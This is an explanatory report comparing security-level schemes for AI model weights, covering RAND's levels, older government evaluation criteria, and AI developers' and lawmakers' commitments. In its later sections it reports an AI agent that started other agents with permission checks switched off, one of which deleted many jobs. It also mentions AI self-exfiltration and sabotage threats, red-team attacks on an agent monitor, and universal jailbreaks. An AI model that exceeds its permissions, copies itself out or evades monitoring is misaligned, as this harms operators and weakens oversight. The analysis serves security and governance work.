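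RAND also leaves others to decide which models need which level. It suggests they consider a model's capabilities, whether these threaten national security, and whether thieves could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

The usual account of RAND's scale is therefore right about what the number stands for. But a company that says "we are at SL3" might mean that its system would probably stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. It might instead mean that it has adopted the measures in the SL3 benchmark. A company could adopt all of them and still lose its weights because someone configured a server badly. RAND also explicitly allows for methods that aren't on the list, and a company could protect its weights well by using those instead.

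One measure at SL5 shows that RAND didn't write the benchmarks for auditors. RAND proposes specialised hardware, like a cryptographic module, for running models that customers can reach. The hardware would hold the weights, answer questions and allow limited further training, but have no function for releasing the weights. Its tamper-proof case should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 has only four levels, so no laboratory could certify a case to that requirement as written.

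### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

The scale would have fewer than five useful levels if either the optimists or the pessimists are right. A company that moves from SL3 to SL5 would, on the optimists' view, lose much speed and convenience and gain very little security. The pessimists think SL5 is impossible, in which case extra spending can at most protect against weaker attackers.

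The pessimists can point to thefts from US intelligence agencies and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which RAND cites as breaches of organisations that had invested heavily in security. These cases show that strong defences can fail, but not how often they do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. The public record therefore understates the danger, but governments may also have kept secret the attacks they stopped, so counting known incidents can't settle the disagreement.

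The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code over a limited connection, 50 to work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 to make copies. The experts disagreed as strongly about limits on outgoing data. Supporters considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while opponents considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

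RAND found it easier to get agreement on which measures to include than on which ones matter most, so unlike CMMC, it doesn't score its measures by importance. A company that has all but one of the SL4 measures can't tell from the benchmark whether the missing one leaves a minor gap or a serious one.

Two priorities had overwhelming agreement. One was good basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its network. The other was confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. In 2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not yet ready for production use.

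### Turning SL5 into requirements

RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, developed it with advice from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

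Their preliminary draft, dated March 2026, repeats RAND's description of OC5 but covers research, software, and the data that enters and leaves a model in addition to the weights. It aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, although the draft has no measures specifically for this.

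The requirements build on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, and the draft fills in some of them or adds guidance. For example, NIST requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which. Under the draft, companies should concentrate on protected models and the keys that encrypt them, and one of the two people must have the highest of the five staff clearances the task force has defined for private companies.

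The draft's central design is a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that has passed testing and is digitally signed can run there, and a physical limit on the enclave's connections is meant to keep the weights in even if everything else fails. Transfers too big for this limit must travel on encrypted disks. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each with at least a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation, a requirement that vendors can meet, unlike RAND's "Level 6".

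Some companies may find the cost too high. Developers often want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that moving this data on disks might make such training infeasible, and they leave open whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to use instead. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Current AI chips also fall short, because their makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

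By design, the draft also includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves most other controls to later versions.

For certification, the bigger gap is in who does the checking. A government official accredits the rooms in which US agencies handle secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the construction rules for those rooms but give the official's role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The company also decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5. So although the draft defines the required measures much more specifically than RAND did, the company in effect assesses its own facility, as at CMMC Level 1.

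The draft also does not provide independent support for RAND's view of what SL5 needs, because at least three people advised on both documents: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, who have both held senior security posts at Google.

### The same attackers, a different asset

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* keeps RAND's five attacker classes and the definitions of the five levels, but adds a new set of measures for protecting techniques, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Weights at SL4 and techniques at ISL4 require different protections against the same class of attacker, which supports the usual account that the number indicates which attackers should be stopped.

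Limits on outgoing data can't stop people from revealing techniques by talking. RAND identified 44 attack vectors for stealing techniques. Most came from the 2024 list, but six were new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation and learning them from former employees. Several vectors were feasible even for OC1 attackers, because they depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

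The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, a team shares sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also bans remote work on protected techniques, restricts travel and lists on-site living quarters among its measures. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its techniques. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its techniques only at ISL2 if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights.

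RAND describes the new levels as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so they require no more evidence than the old ones did. But the researchers did add a numerical check for levels that were too weak or too strong, replacing the general discussion they relied on in 2024. Twenty experts judged whether each class of attacker could use an attack vector and whether the proposed measures would counter it, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers.

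The check compares one set of opinions with another, and nobody attacked a real system. The experts also answered yes or no, and RAND added up their answers and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that the experts were evenly divided about an attack, even if each was certain.

The experts' professional backgrounds seem to have influenced their answers. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. With a different mix of experts, RAND might have set different requirements for the upper levels.

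## Earlier schemes that combined or separated these measures

RAND barely specified how to choose a level in its scheme or what evidence would show that a company has reached it. Older security schemes specified both, some using one number for several measures and others giving each measure its own scale.

### The Orange Book: features and assurance together

By the 1970s, people with different security clearances often shared one large military computer. The US Department of Defense needed to know which computers it could trust to keep a Top Secret file from a user cleared only for Secret. It published ratings for such computers in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), a revision of a 1983 edition and usually called the Orange Book.

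| Class | Main new features | Main new grounds for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | Testing |
| C2 | A log of each person's actions | Testing |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" on data, and access rules that use them | Informal statement of the security policy, thorough analysis and testing by a skilled team |
| B2 | Login that malicious software can't easily interfere with | Formal model of the policy, modular design, search for hidden channels |
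| B3 | Alarms for the security administrator, safe recovery after a crash | Small and simple security core, tests that reveal no design flaws |
| A1 | None | Formal specification of the design, checked against the policy model |

A further class, D, was for computers that evaluators had examined and failed.

From B1 upwards, a program could read a file only if its user's clearance was at least as high as the file's label. It could write to a file only if the label was at least as high as the clearance it was running under. The writing rule is meant to stop a malicious program, run by mistake by a Secret-cleared user, from copying Secret data into a Confidential file. It also lets a program running at Secret add to a Top Secret file, which seems backwards. A malicious program might still get around the rule through a hidden channel, for example by filling and emptying a shared disk in a pattern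 that another program reads as ones and zeros. B2 developers had to search for such channels.

A step up the scale could therefore mean a new protection or better evidence that an existing one worked. Moving from C2 to B1 mainly added the labels. A1 computers had the same functions as B3 computers, but their developers had analysed the design more rigorously.

The Orange Book described B2 computers as relatively resistant to penetration and B3 computers as highly resistant, but did not specify an attacker. Evaluators had to test both claims, and a computer could qualify for B3 only if the tests found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable mistakes in the code.

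### Choosing a class from the risk index

The Orange Book rated products but had no rule for deciding which class a particular office needed. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) supplied one:

risk index = maximum data sensitivity − minimum user clearance

| Rating | Least-cleared user | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncleared | Unclassified |
| 1 | Authorised to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified |
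| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a standard investigation | |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a more extensive investigation | Top Secret |

Data ratings jump from 3 for Secret to 5 for Top Secret because the loss of Top Secret data causes "exceptionally grave damage", while the loss of Secret data causes only "serious damage". Data in special categories, which require separate permission to access, can rate as high as 7.

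The index determined the minimum class:

| Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|
| 0 | C2, for sensitive or classified data |
| 1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 |
| 4 | A1 |
| 5 or more | Beyond the technology of the time |

Suppose a computer holds Top Secret data (5), and its least-cleared user has a Secret clearance (3). The index is 5 − 3 = 2, so the computer needs a B2 rating. If every user is cleared for all the data, the index is 0 and C2 is enough, even though the data is Top Secret. Under CMMC, by contrast, more sensitive information requires a higher level no matter how well the contractor has vetted its staff.

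The index partly measures the insider threat, since a clearance indicates how thoroughly the government has investigated someone. It also covers people who never use the computer directly. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) gives the example of an office whose computer holds Secret data (3) and whose users are cleared for Confidential (2). This computer needs only B1. If the office sends its reports unchecked to uncleared people (0), those people count as users, so the index rises from 1 to 3 and B1 is no longer adequate.

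The table applied to "open" environments, where nobody could be sure that the programmers had not planted malicious code. In a "closed" environment, with cleared programmers and strict control over changes, B2 was enough for an index of 3. When the index was too high for any computer, the centre told offices to add guards, vetting or administrative procedures.

The centre left the severity of the threat out of the index. It acknowledged that this could affect the risk, but preferred an index that every office could calculate in the same way. The uniform calculation made the index crude. A clerk who could only enter meal orders raised it as much as a programmer with the same clearance. Managers could choose a higher class if they had many such users or a large volume of the most sensitive data, but the formula included no rule for when to do so.

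### What a single scale rewarded

The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that the Orange Book's combination of features and assurance gave vendors a few clear targets and buyers a short way to state what they wanted. It also made evaluators faster, because they saw many products with the same features. But the report found that this approach held back products the Orange Book's authors hadn't planned for.

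A bank, for instance, may care more about stopping a clerk from altering accounts than about keeping them secret. A computer built for that purpose might not qualify for any Orange Book class, and if it did, its extra protections did not count toward its rating. A government-funded project called LOCK exceeded the requirements for A1, but there was no higher class. When the council was writing, no rated computer had network software in its evaluated version, so connecting one to a network could void its rating.

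The council also found that users had begun to apply the ratings to things they didn't fit. Some said that a whole network of computers from different vendors "needed to be B1". The Defense Department had warned that rating a product did not mean approving it for use in a particular place, which an official had to decide separately.

### ITSEC: three separate results

By 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom each had their own evaluation criteria or were developing them, and manufacturers didn't want to satisfy a different set in each country. The four governments agreed on a common set, which the British Department of Trade and Industry published as *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991).

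They split the Orange Book's single scale because it reflected one customer's priority, which was keeping classified information secret. ITSEC also had to suit businesses that cared about the accuracy of their records or keeping a service running. It therefore reported three things separately:

| What ITSEC reported | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Functionality (what the product does) | Ten example classes, or a list that the sponsor writes |
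| Correctness (confidence that the developer built it properly) | E0 (inadequate) to E6 |
| Strength of mechanisms (resistance to direct attack) | Basic, medium or high |

The functionality and correctness scales could reproduce the Orange Book's classes. B3 corresponded to functionality class F-B3 with correctness level E5, and A1 to F-B3 with E6, which made it clear that A1 added only assurance over B3.

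ITSEC's rating for strength of mechanisms had no direct counterpart in the Orange Book. "Basic" meant protection against accidents, "medium" against attackers with limited opportunities or resources, and "high" against all but those with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources. The developer of a device that accepts a four-digit PIN and never locks out a wrong guesser could prove that the software compares PINs exactly as specified. That proof would support a high correctness level, but a patient thief could still guess the PIN. ITSEC treated such a combination of high correctness and low strength as unlikely, but reporting strength separately let a buyer see it if it occurred.

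The results were not completely independent. If evaluators found an exploitable weakness and the developer didn't remove it, the product received E0 however well documented it was. For encryption, evaluators relied on a statement from a national authority instead of analysing its strength themselves.

Buyers lost the Orange Book's simplicity. Ten functionality classes, six passing correctness levels and three strengths allow

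10 × 6 × 3 = 180

combinations, even before a sponsor writes its own list of functions. The Orange Book had six passing classes, and its authors had chosen features that belonged together. A vendor could now combine elaborate access controls with no log of who had used them, and ask for an evaluation of that. The National Research Council, which was looking at a 1990 draft, worried about combinations like this and about confusion among buyers. It still favoured separating the measures somewhat more than the Orange Book did, with optional guidance on which ones worked well together.

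Common Criteria, which merged the American, European and Canadian criteria, kept most of these measures separate. According to a brochure by the Common Criteria Project, buyers can specify a product's functions through a protection profile and choose the EAL independently. Profiles restored some of the ready-made combinations that buyers had lost. Early versions of Common Criteria also rated strength separately, but later versions dropped that rating and covered strength in the vulnerability analysis, which uses a scale of attack potential. The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book on 24 October 2002, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*.

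### The NSA's table of value and threat

Once strength and assurance had separate scales, someone had to decide how much of each a system needed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed a method for this in its Information Assurance Technical Framework, a guide for designers of secure government systems. The NSA called the combination of strength and assurance "robustness".

The designer first rated the information from V1 to V5, according to the harm that a failure of protection would cause, and then rated the threat from T1 to T7. T1 covered accidents, such as someone tripping over a power cord, and T7 covered extremely sophisticated attackers with abundant resources who would take extreme risks, such as a nation-state in a crisis. Some neighbouring ratings differed only in how much risk the attacker would take. For example, T4 and T5 both described sophisticated attackers with moderate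 resources, but those at T4 would take little risk and those at T5 would take significant risk.

Each pair of ratings led to a strength of mechanism level (SML1 to SML3) and an EAL. These are 12 of the table's 35 cells:

| Harm if protection fails | T1 | T3 | T5 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: negligible | SML1, EAL1 | SML1, EAL1 | SML1, EAL2 | SML1, EAL2 |
| V3: some damage | SML1, EAL1 | SML1, EAL2 | SML2, EAL3 | SML2, EAL4 |
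| V5: exceptionally grave damage | SML2, EAL2 | SML3, EAL4 | SML3, EAL6 | SML3, EAL7 |

Suppose a military depot keeps its delivery plans on a computer. Losing them would do some damage (V3), and the depot expects sophisticated attackers who will take significant risks, such as terrorists (T5). The table gives SML2 and EAL3. A second table lists mechanisms at each strength. For keeping the plans secret at SML2, it requires encryption keys of at least 80 bits, so the designer looks for a product with such keys and an EAL3 certificate. If the depot later adds information whose loss would be exceptionally grave, the requirement rises to SML3 and EAL6. The framework listed no key length for encryption at SML3, and designers were to consult an NSA engineer.

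The cells were starting points for a designer's judgement, and some details are out of date. For example, NIST now sets a minimum of 112 bits for the same kind of key.

The threat rating also meant something different from an attacker class in RAND's scheme. It helped select the protection levels, but those levels were not a claim that the system could resist the attacker. At V1 and T7, for example, a nation-state may attack, but the information is worth so little that the table gives only SML1 and EAL2, which nobody would expect to stop a nation-state. Someone who knew only that a product had SML2 and EAL3 couldn't work out which pair of ratings had led to them.

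The Defense Department soon replaced the 35 cells with three grades of robustness in its Instruction 8500.2 of 2003: basic, medium and high. *An Analysis of Department of Defense Instruction 8500.2 'Information Assurance (IA) Implementation'* (Campbell, 2012) counts 157 controls in the instruction and nine baseline levels, which combined three grades of mission importance with three of confidentiality. One control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, required products of at least basic robustness for protecting information that the department had released to the public. This control set the grade by the kind of information alone, so nobody had to rate the attacker.

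Protection profiles used the three grades. One example is the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Application-level Firewall In Basic Robustness Environments* (2007). The top grade was harder to define. One profile at that grade covered separation kernels, small programs that keep other software on the same computer apart. A kernel can do this reliably only with help from the hardware, and Common Criteria had no requirements for establishing confidence in such hardware mechanisms. *Assurance Considerations for a Highly Robust TOE* describes the new requirements that had to be written for the profile. A kernel by the American company Green Hills Software received a certificate under the profile in 2008, and the NSA withdrew the profile in 2011.

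By then the American scheme was abandoning EALs. An EAL made up half of each entry in the NSA's table, so the table could no longer be used in its original form. In 2014 the Defense Department replaced its 2003 instruction and adopted NIST's catalogue of controls. Officials first select controls from the catalogue according to the harm a failure would cause, then consider particular threats when they adjust the selection.

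A similar approach survives in Canada. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating robustness for boundary controls* gives criteria for choosing strength and assurance together where two networks meet. Its tables cover the possible injury and the difference in clearance between the two sides, so it also resembles the Orange Book's risk index.

### IEC 62443: attackers, targets and capabilities

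IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It comes closer to RAND's approach than the other schemes in this section, because it defines four security levels by the attacker:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | | | |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
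| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The definitions don't specify budgets or team sizes, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a criminal gang belongs at SL 2 or SL 3. The descriptions used to define RAND SL3 and RAND SL4 are much more specific.

IEC 62443 also uses the same four numbers for three purposes. The *target level* is the level a plant's owner decides one part of the plant needs. The *capability level* is the level a product can provide when properly configured. The *achieved level* is the level the installed system provides. A waterworks might set a target of 3 for its pumps and buy a controller with a capability of 2. It could still achieve 3 for access by putting a gateway with stricter login rules in front of the controller. Leaving the controller's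 default password in place would instead result in a very low achieved level.

Each of these levels can be seven numbers, one for each group of requirements: authentication, control of what users may do, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, incident response and availability. The waterworks might want level 3 for integrity, since a false command could poison the supply, but only level 1 for the confidentiality of its pump readings. A single overall number would not show this choice, just as a FIPS module's overall level does not show its separate area ratings.

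Certificates for products concern capability, and assessors work from lists of requirements. Industry programmes such as ISASecure check that a product has the functions listed for the level, review how the developer built it and test it for known vulnerabilities. For human users, the list for components grows like this:

| Capability level | Requirement for human users |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Identify and authenticate them |
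| SL 2 | Identify each one uniquely |
| SL 3 | Use more than one factor on every interface |
| SL 4 | Nothing further |

A component with SL 4 therefore needs no stronger login than one with SL 3, although it is meant to withstand better-funded and more determined attackers. Other requirements increase at SL 4. But the committee assigned requirements to levels by expert judgement, much as RAND did, and an assessor who confirms that a product meets the requirements has not shown that it would stop the attacker in the level's definition.

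There is little public evidence on whether the lists deliver that resistance. The closest test is *OT:ICEFALL*, a 2022 study by the security company Forescout that described 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten vendors. About 74% of the affected product families had some kind of security certification. Many of the flaws were basic, such as missing authentication or weak password protection, and Forescout partly blamed evaluations that covered too little of a product or only checked that its security functions existed. Forescout sells protection for industrial networks. Its 74% figure covers several certification schemes, and the study doesn't compare certified products with uncertified ones, so it can't show whether an SL 3 product resists attack better than an SL 2 one. It does show that certified products can have flaws that a modestly skilled attacker could exploit.

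A draft European amendment from the Greek standards body ELOT, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), may strengthen the evidence requirement. Its contents list includes a new subclause called "Security evaluation" and changes to the descriptions of capability levels.

### Digital identity: one level becomes three

NIST's SP 800-63 guidelines cover how US agencies should identify people who use their online services. From 2004 the guidelines had four levels of assurance, which combined how carefully the agency had checked who someone was with how securely that person logged in. The weakest part set the overall result:

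level of assurance = min(identity check, login, other parts)

NIST illustrated the problem with a service on which people record their own health data. Such a service needs a secure login because the data is private, but the agency may have no reason to know a user's real name. With a Level 3 login and a Level 1 identity check, the service was only Level 1 overall. To reach Level 3, the agency had to collect identity documents it didn't need, which inconvenienced users and increased the amount of personal data that could be stolen.

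In 2017 NIST replaced the single level with three:

| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Identity Assurance Level (IAL) | How well the agency has established who the person is |
| Authentication Assurance Level (AAL) | How sure the agency can be that the same person is logging in again |
| Federation Assurance Level (FAL) | How securely one organisation passes the result of a login to another |

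Each scale runs from 1 to 3. The health service could now choose AAL2, which requires two factors, and skip the identity check. FAL applies only when another organisation handles the login, so many services don't need it.

The 2025 revision, SP 800-63-4, kept the three scales but changed the lowest identity level, IAL1, which used to require no identity check and now requires a basic one. An agency that needs no check can say so without claiming a level. Agencies must offer a login method that resists phishing (fake websites that collect passwords) at AAL2 and require one at AAL3.

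The revision also sets out the selection rule in more detail. For each group of users, an agency rates the harm a failure could do as low, moderate or high, which gives an initial level of 1, 2 or 3. It does this separately for identity checks, logins and federation, because giving an account to the wrong person can do different harm from letting a thief into the right person's account. The agency then adjusts the levels for privacy, ease of use and the threats it faces, and records its reasons. After launch, it must keep measuring how well the protections work.

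Private bodies such as the Kantara Initiative assess services; NIST doesn't certify them. A company can get its identity checks approved at IAL2 without offering a login service.

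## What developers, laws and reviewers now say about weight security

AI companies and lawmakers have taken parts of these older schemes but adopted none of them in full. One company lists the attackers it intends to stop, another refers to RAND's levels, and a law may require only that a company publish its security practices. An auditor would check something different in each case.

### Attackers in and out of scope

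Anthropic's main security promise is about attackers. In May 2025 it adopted a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), some against misuse of its models and some against theft of their weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said who the second kind should stop. The RAND classes in this table are approximate matches:

| Attacker | ASL-3 | Nearest RAND class |
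|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | In scope | Up to OC3 |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | In scope | No exact match |
| Employee without access to the systems that process weights | In scope | Part of OC3 |
| Employee who has that access or can request it | Out of scope | OC3 |
| Employee working for a state | Out of scope | OC4 and OC5 |
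| State that uses new attack methods on a chosen target | Out of scope | OC4 and OC5 |

A company could meet every ASL-3 commitment and still not reach SL3, because RAND's third class of attackers includes a disgruntled researcher who can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic's list leaves that person out. The matching numbers are a coincidence, since Anthropic modelled its levels on laboratory biosafety levels.

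Before May 2025 Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives its reasons for excluding more. One danger it was guarding against was that many people would use a model without safeguards to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get such access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and said few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other danger was an AI system sabotaging the company's research from inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

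The argument about weapons is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one employee could at once give everyone access to the model without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't take back the published file, whereas it can block a jailbreak after discovering it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with nation-states that use new chains of zero-day flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. An auditor who found that an administrator could steal the weights would therefore not have found a breach of ASL-3.

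Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. It also says that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as the company checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to train a copy of a model from its answers.

### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

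The August report also describes ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, these include a limit on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hardware keys for logging in. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must verify their identity again every hour. An auditor could check each of these much as a CMMC assessor checks a requirement.

Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which six. The redactions matter because a control can exist and still cover very little. For instance, a limit on outgoing data might apply to every connection or only to one kind of access, and RAND's limits differ in this way between SL3 and SL4.

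The same report describes an incident involving a similar gap in a different safeguard. Anthropic monitors some, but not all, of the AI agents its staff use. One employee whom the monitoring didn't cover gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Nobody stole any weights, but an agent that only copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

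The ten controls describe what Anthropic does now and are not a fixed standard. Its earlier policies defined each safety level by a list of required controls. For future levels, Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and has moved towards a resistance claim, preferring to say what a developer should be able to argue and about which attackers. Under the July policy, Anthropic could drop one of the ten controls and still comply, because it must either keep to the practices in its latest risk report or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

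This approach lets a company replace a control when a better one appears, without waiting for a revised standard. It is also harder to audit. An auditor can use a log to check whether two people approved each access to the weights, but judging an argument about what a criminal group could do takes expertise, and two experts may disagree.

### RAND levels without a commitment

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie stronger security to more dangerous capabilities, so these parts of their policies are selection rules. The Google DeepMind column below comes from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, and the OpenAI column comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

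| What the model can do | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with limited skills or resources to make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections | RAND SL2 | "High" security standard |
| Automate AI research | Roughly RAND SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | RAND SL4, as a recommendation | "Critical" standard, not yet defined |

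OpenAI's "High" standard gives examples of controls, such as restricted access, encryption and outside audits, so it mostly concerns measures and evidence. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI says it will halt development until it has defined the standard for that level. Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbers directly, so its levels, like RAND's, can mean either a list of measures or a class of attacker.

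Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts SL4 in the second group, so the reference to SL4 is not a promise about Anthropic's own security. Anthropic reasons that a developer that paused to improve its safeguards might fall behind less careful ones, which would then set the pace of development.

That reasoning applies to weight theft only when a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal, because better security at Anthropic then makes little difference to a thief. If no rival has such a model, better security denies the thief a capability that is unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that it has contained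 the catastrophic risks.

The recommendation of SL4 now applies to Anthropic itself. The policy's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, whether observed or only expected by Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had said in August that its security was not designed to stop the attackers that SL4 covers. An auditor could record the gap between the recommendation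 and Anthropic's practice, but could not call it a broken commitment.

Which attackers count can also change under Anthropic's recommendation. It asks developers to defend against the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If two countries joined such a regime, their developers would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their weights. RAND's definition of SL4 has no such exception, so a company in one of those countries could then satisfy Anthropic's recommendation without reaching SL4.

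### What outside reviewers examine

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of its redactions. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. In Common Criteria, by contrast, the developer picks a laboratory and pays it.

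But these reviewers assess the reasoning in a document, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory tries to break the product. Anthropic looks for reviewers who have tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. It can divide a report among specialists, but its selection criteria don't include experience of breaking into networks. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

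Two published reviews of the August report, neither mainly about weight security, had very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, although it made no redactions. For the later review of automated research, METR also saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

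Evaluators can also gather evidence by testing a developer's systems directly. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If any of these evaluators tested weight protection in the same way, an auditor would have better evidence than Anthropic's description.

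### What the law lets an auditor check

Laws on AI security have so far left most of the choices to companies or to officials:

| Rule | Who chooses the attackers | Who chooses the measures | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The company, within limits | The Code, with room for alternatives | Whether the measures meet the company's stated goal |
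| California's SB 53 | The company, if it names any | The company | Whether the company does what it has published |
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | Whatever requirements the department writes |

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

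A draft from March 2025 would have made RAND SL3 the minimum. The final Code has no RAND level, so each company writes its own resistance claim, as a developer does in a Common Criteria Security Target. A company might interpret "insiders" to include an office worker with no access to the weights but exclude the engineers who have it, as ASL-3 does. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, would have to decide whether that satisfies the Code.

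The Code is more specific about measures. It calls for encryption of stored weights at a stated strength, background checks on people who could access them, and precautions against a model copying itself to outside systems. A company can use alternative measures that achieve the same objective. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. It will cover more of a company's older models as open models improve.

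California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that publishes a vague framework is held to less than one that publishes a precise one.

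SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, but saw no sign that anyone had used the copy, it would not have to report the theft under that provision. A report made after someone had been hurt would come too late to help protect the weights.

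Anthropic addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Violating that policy, including the part that lists attackers, therefore does not automatically break California law.

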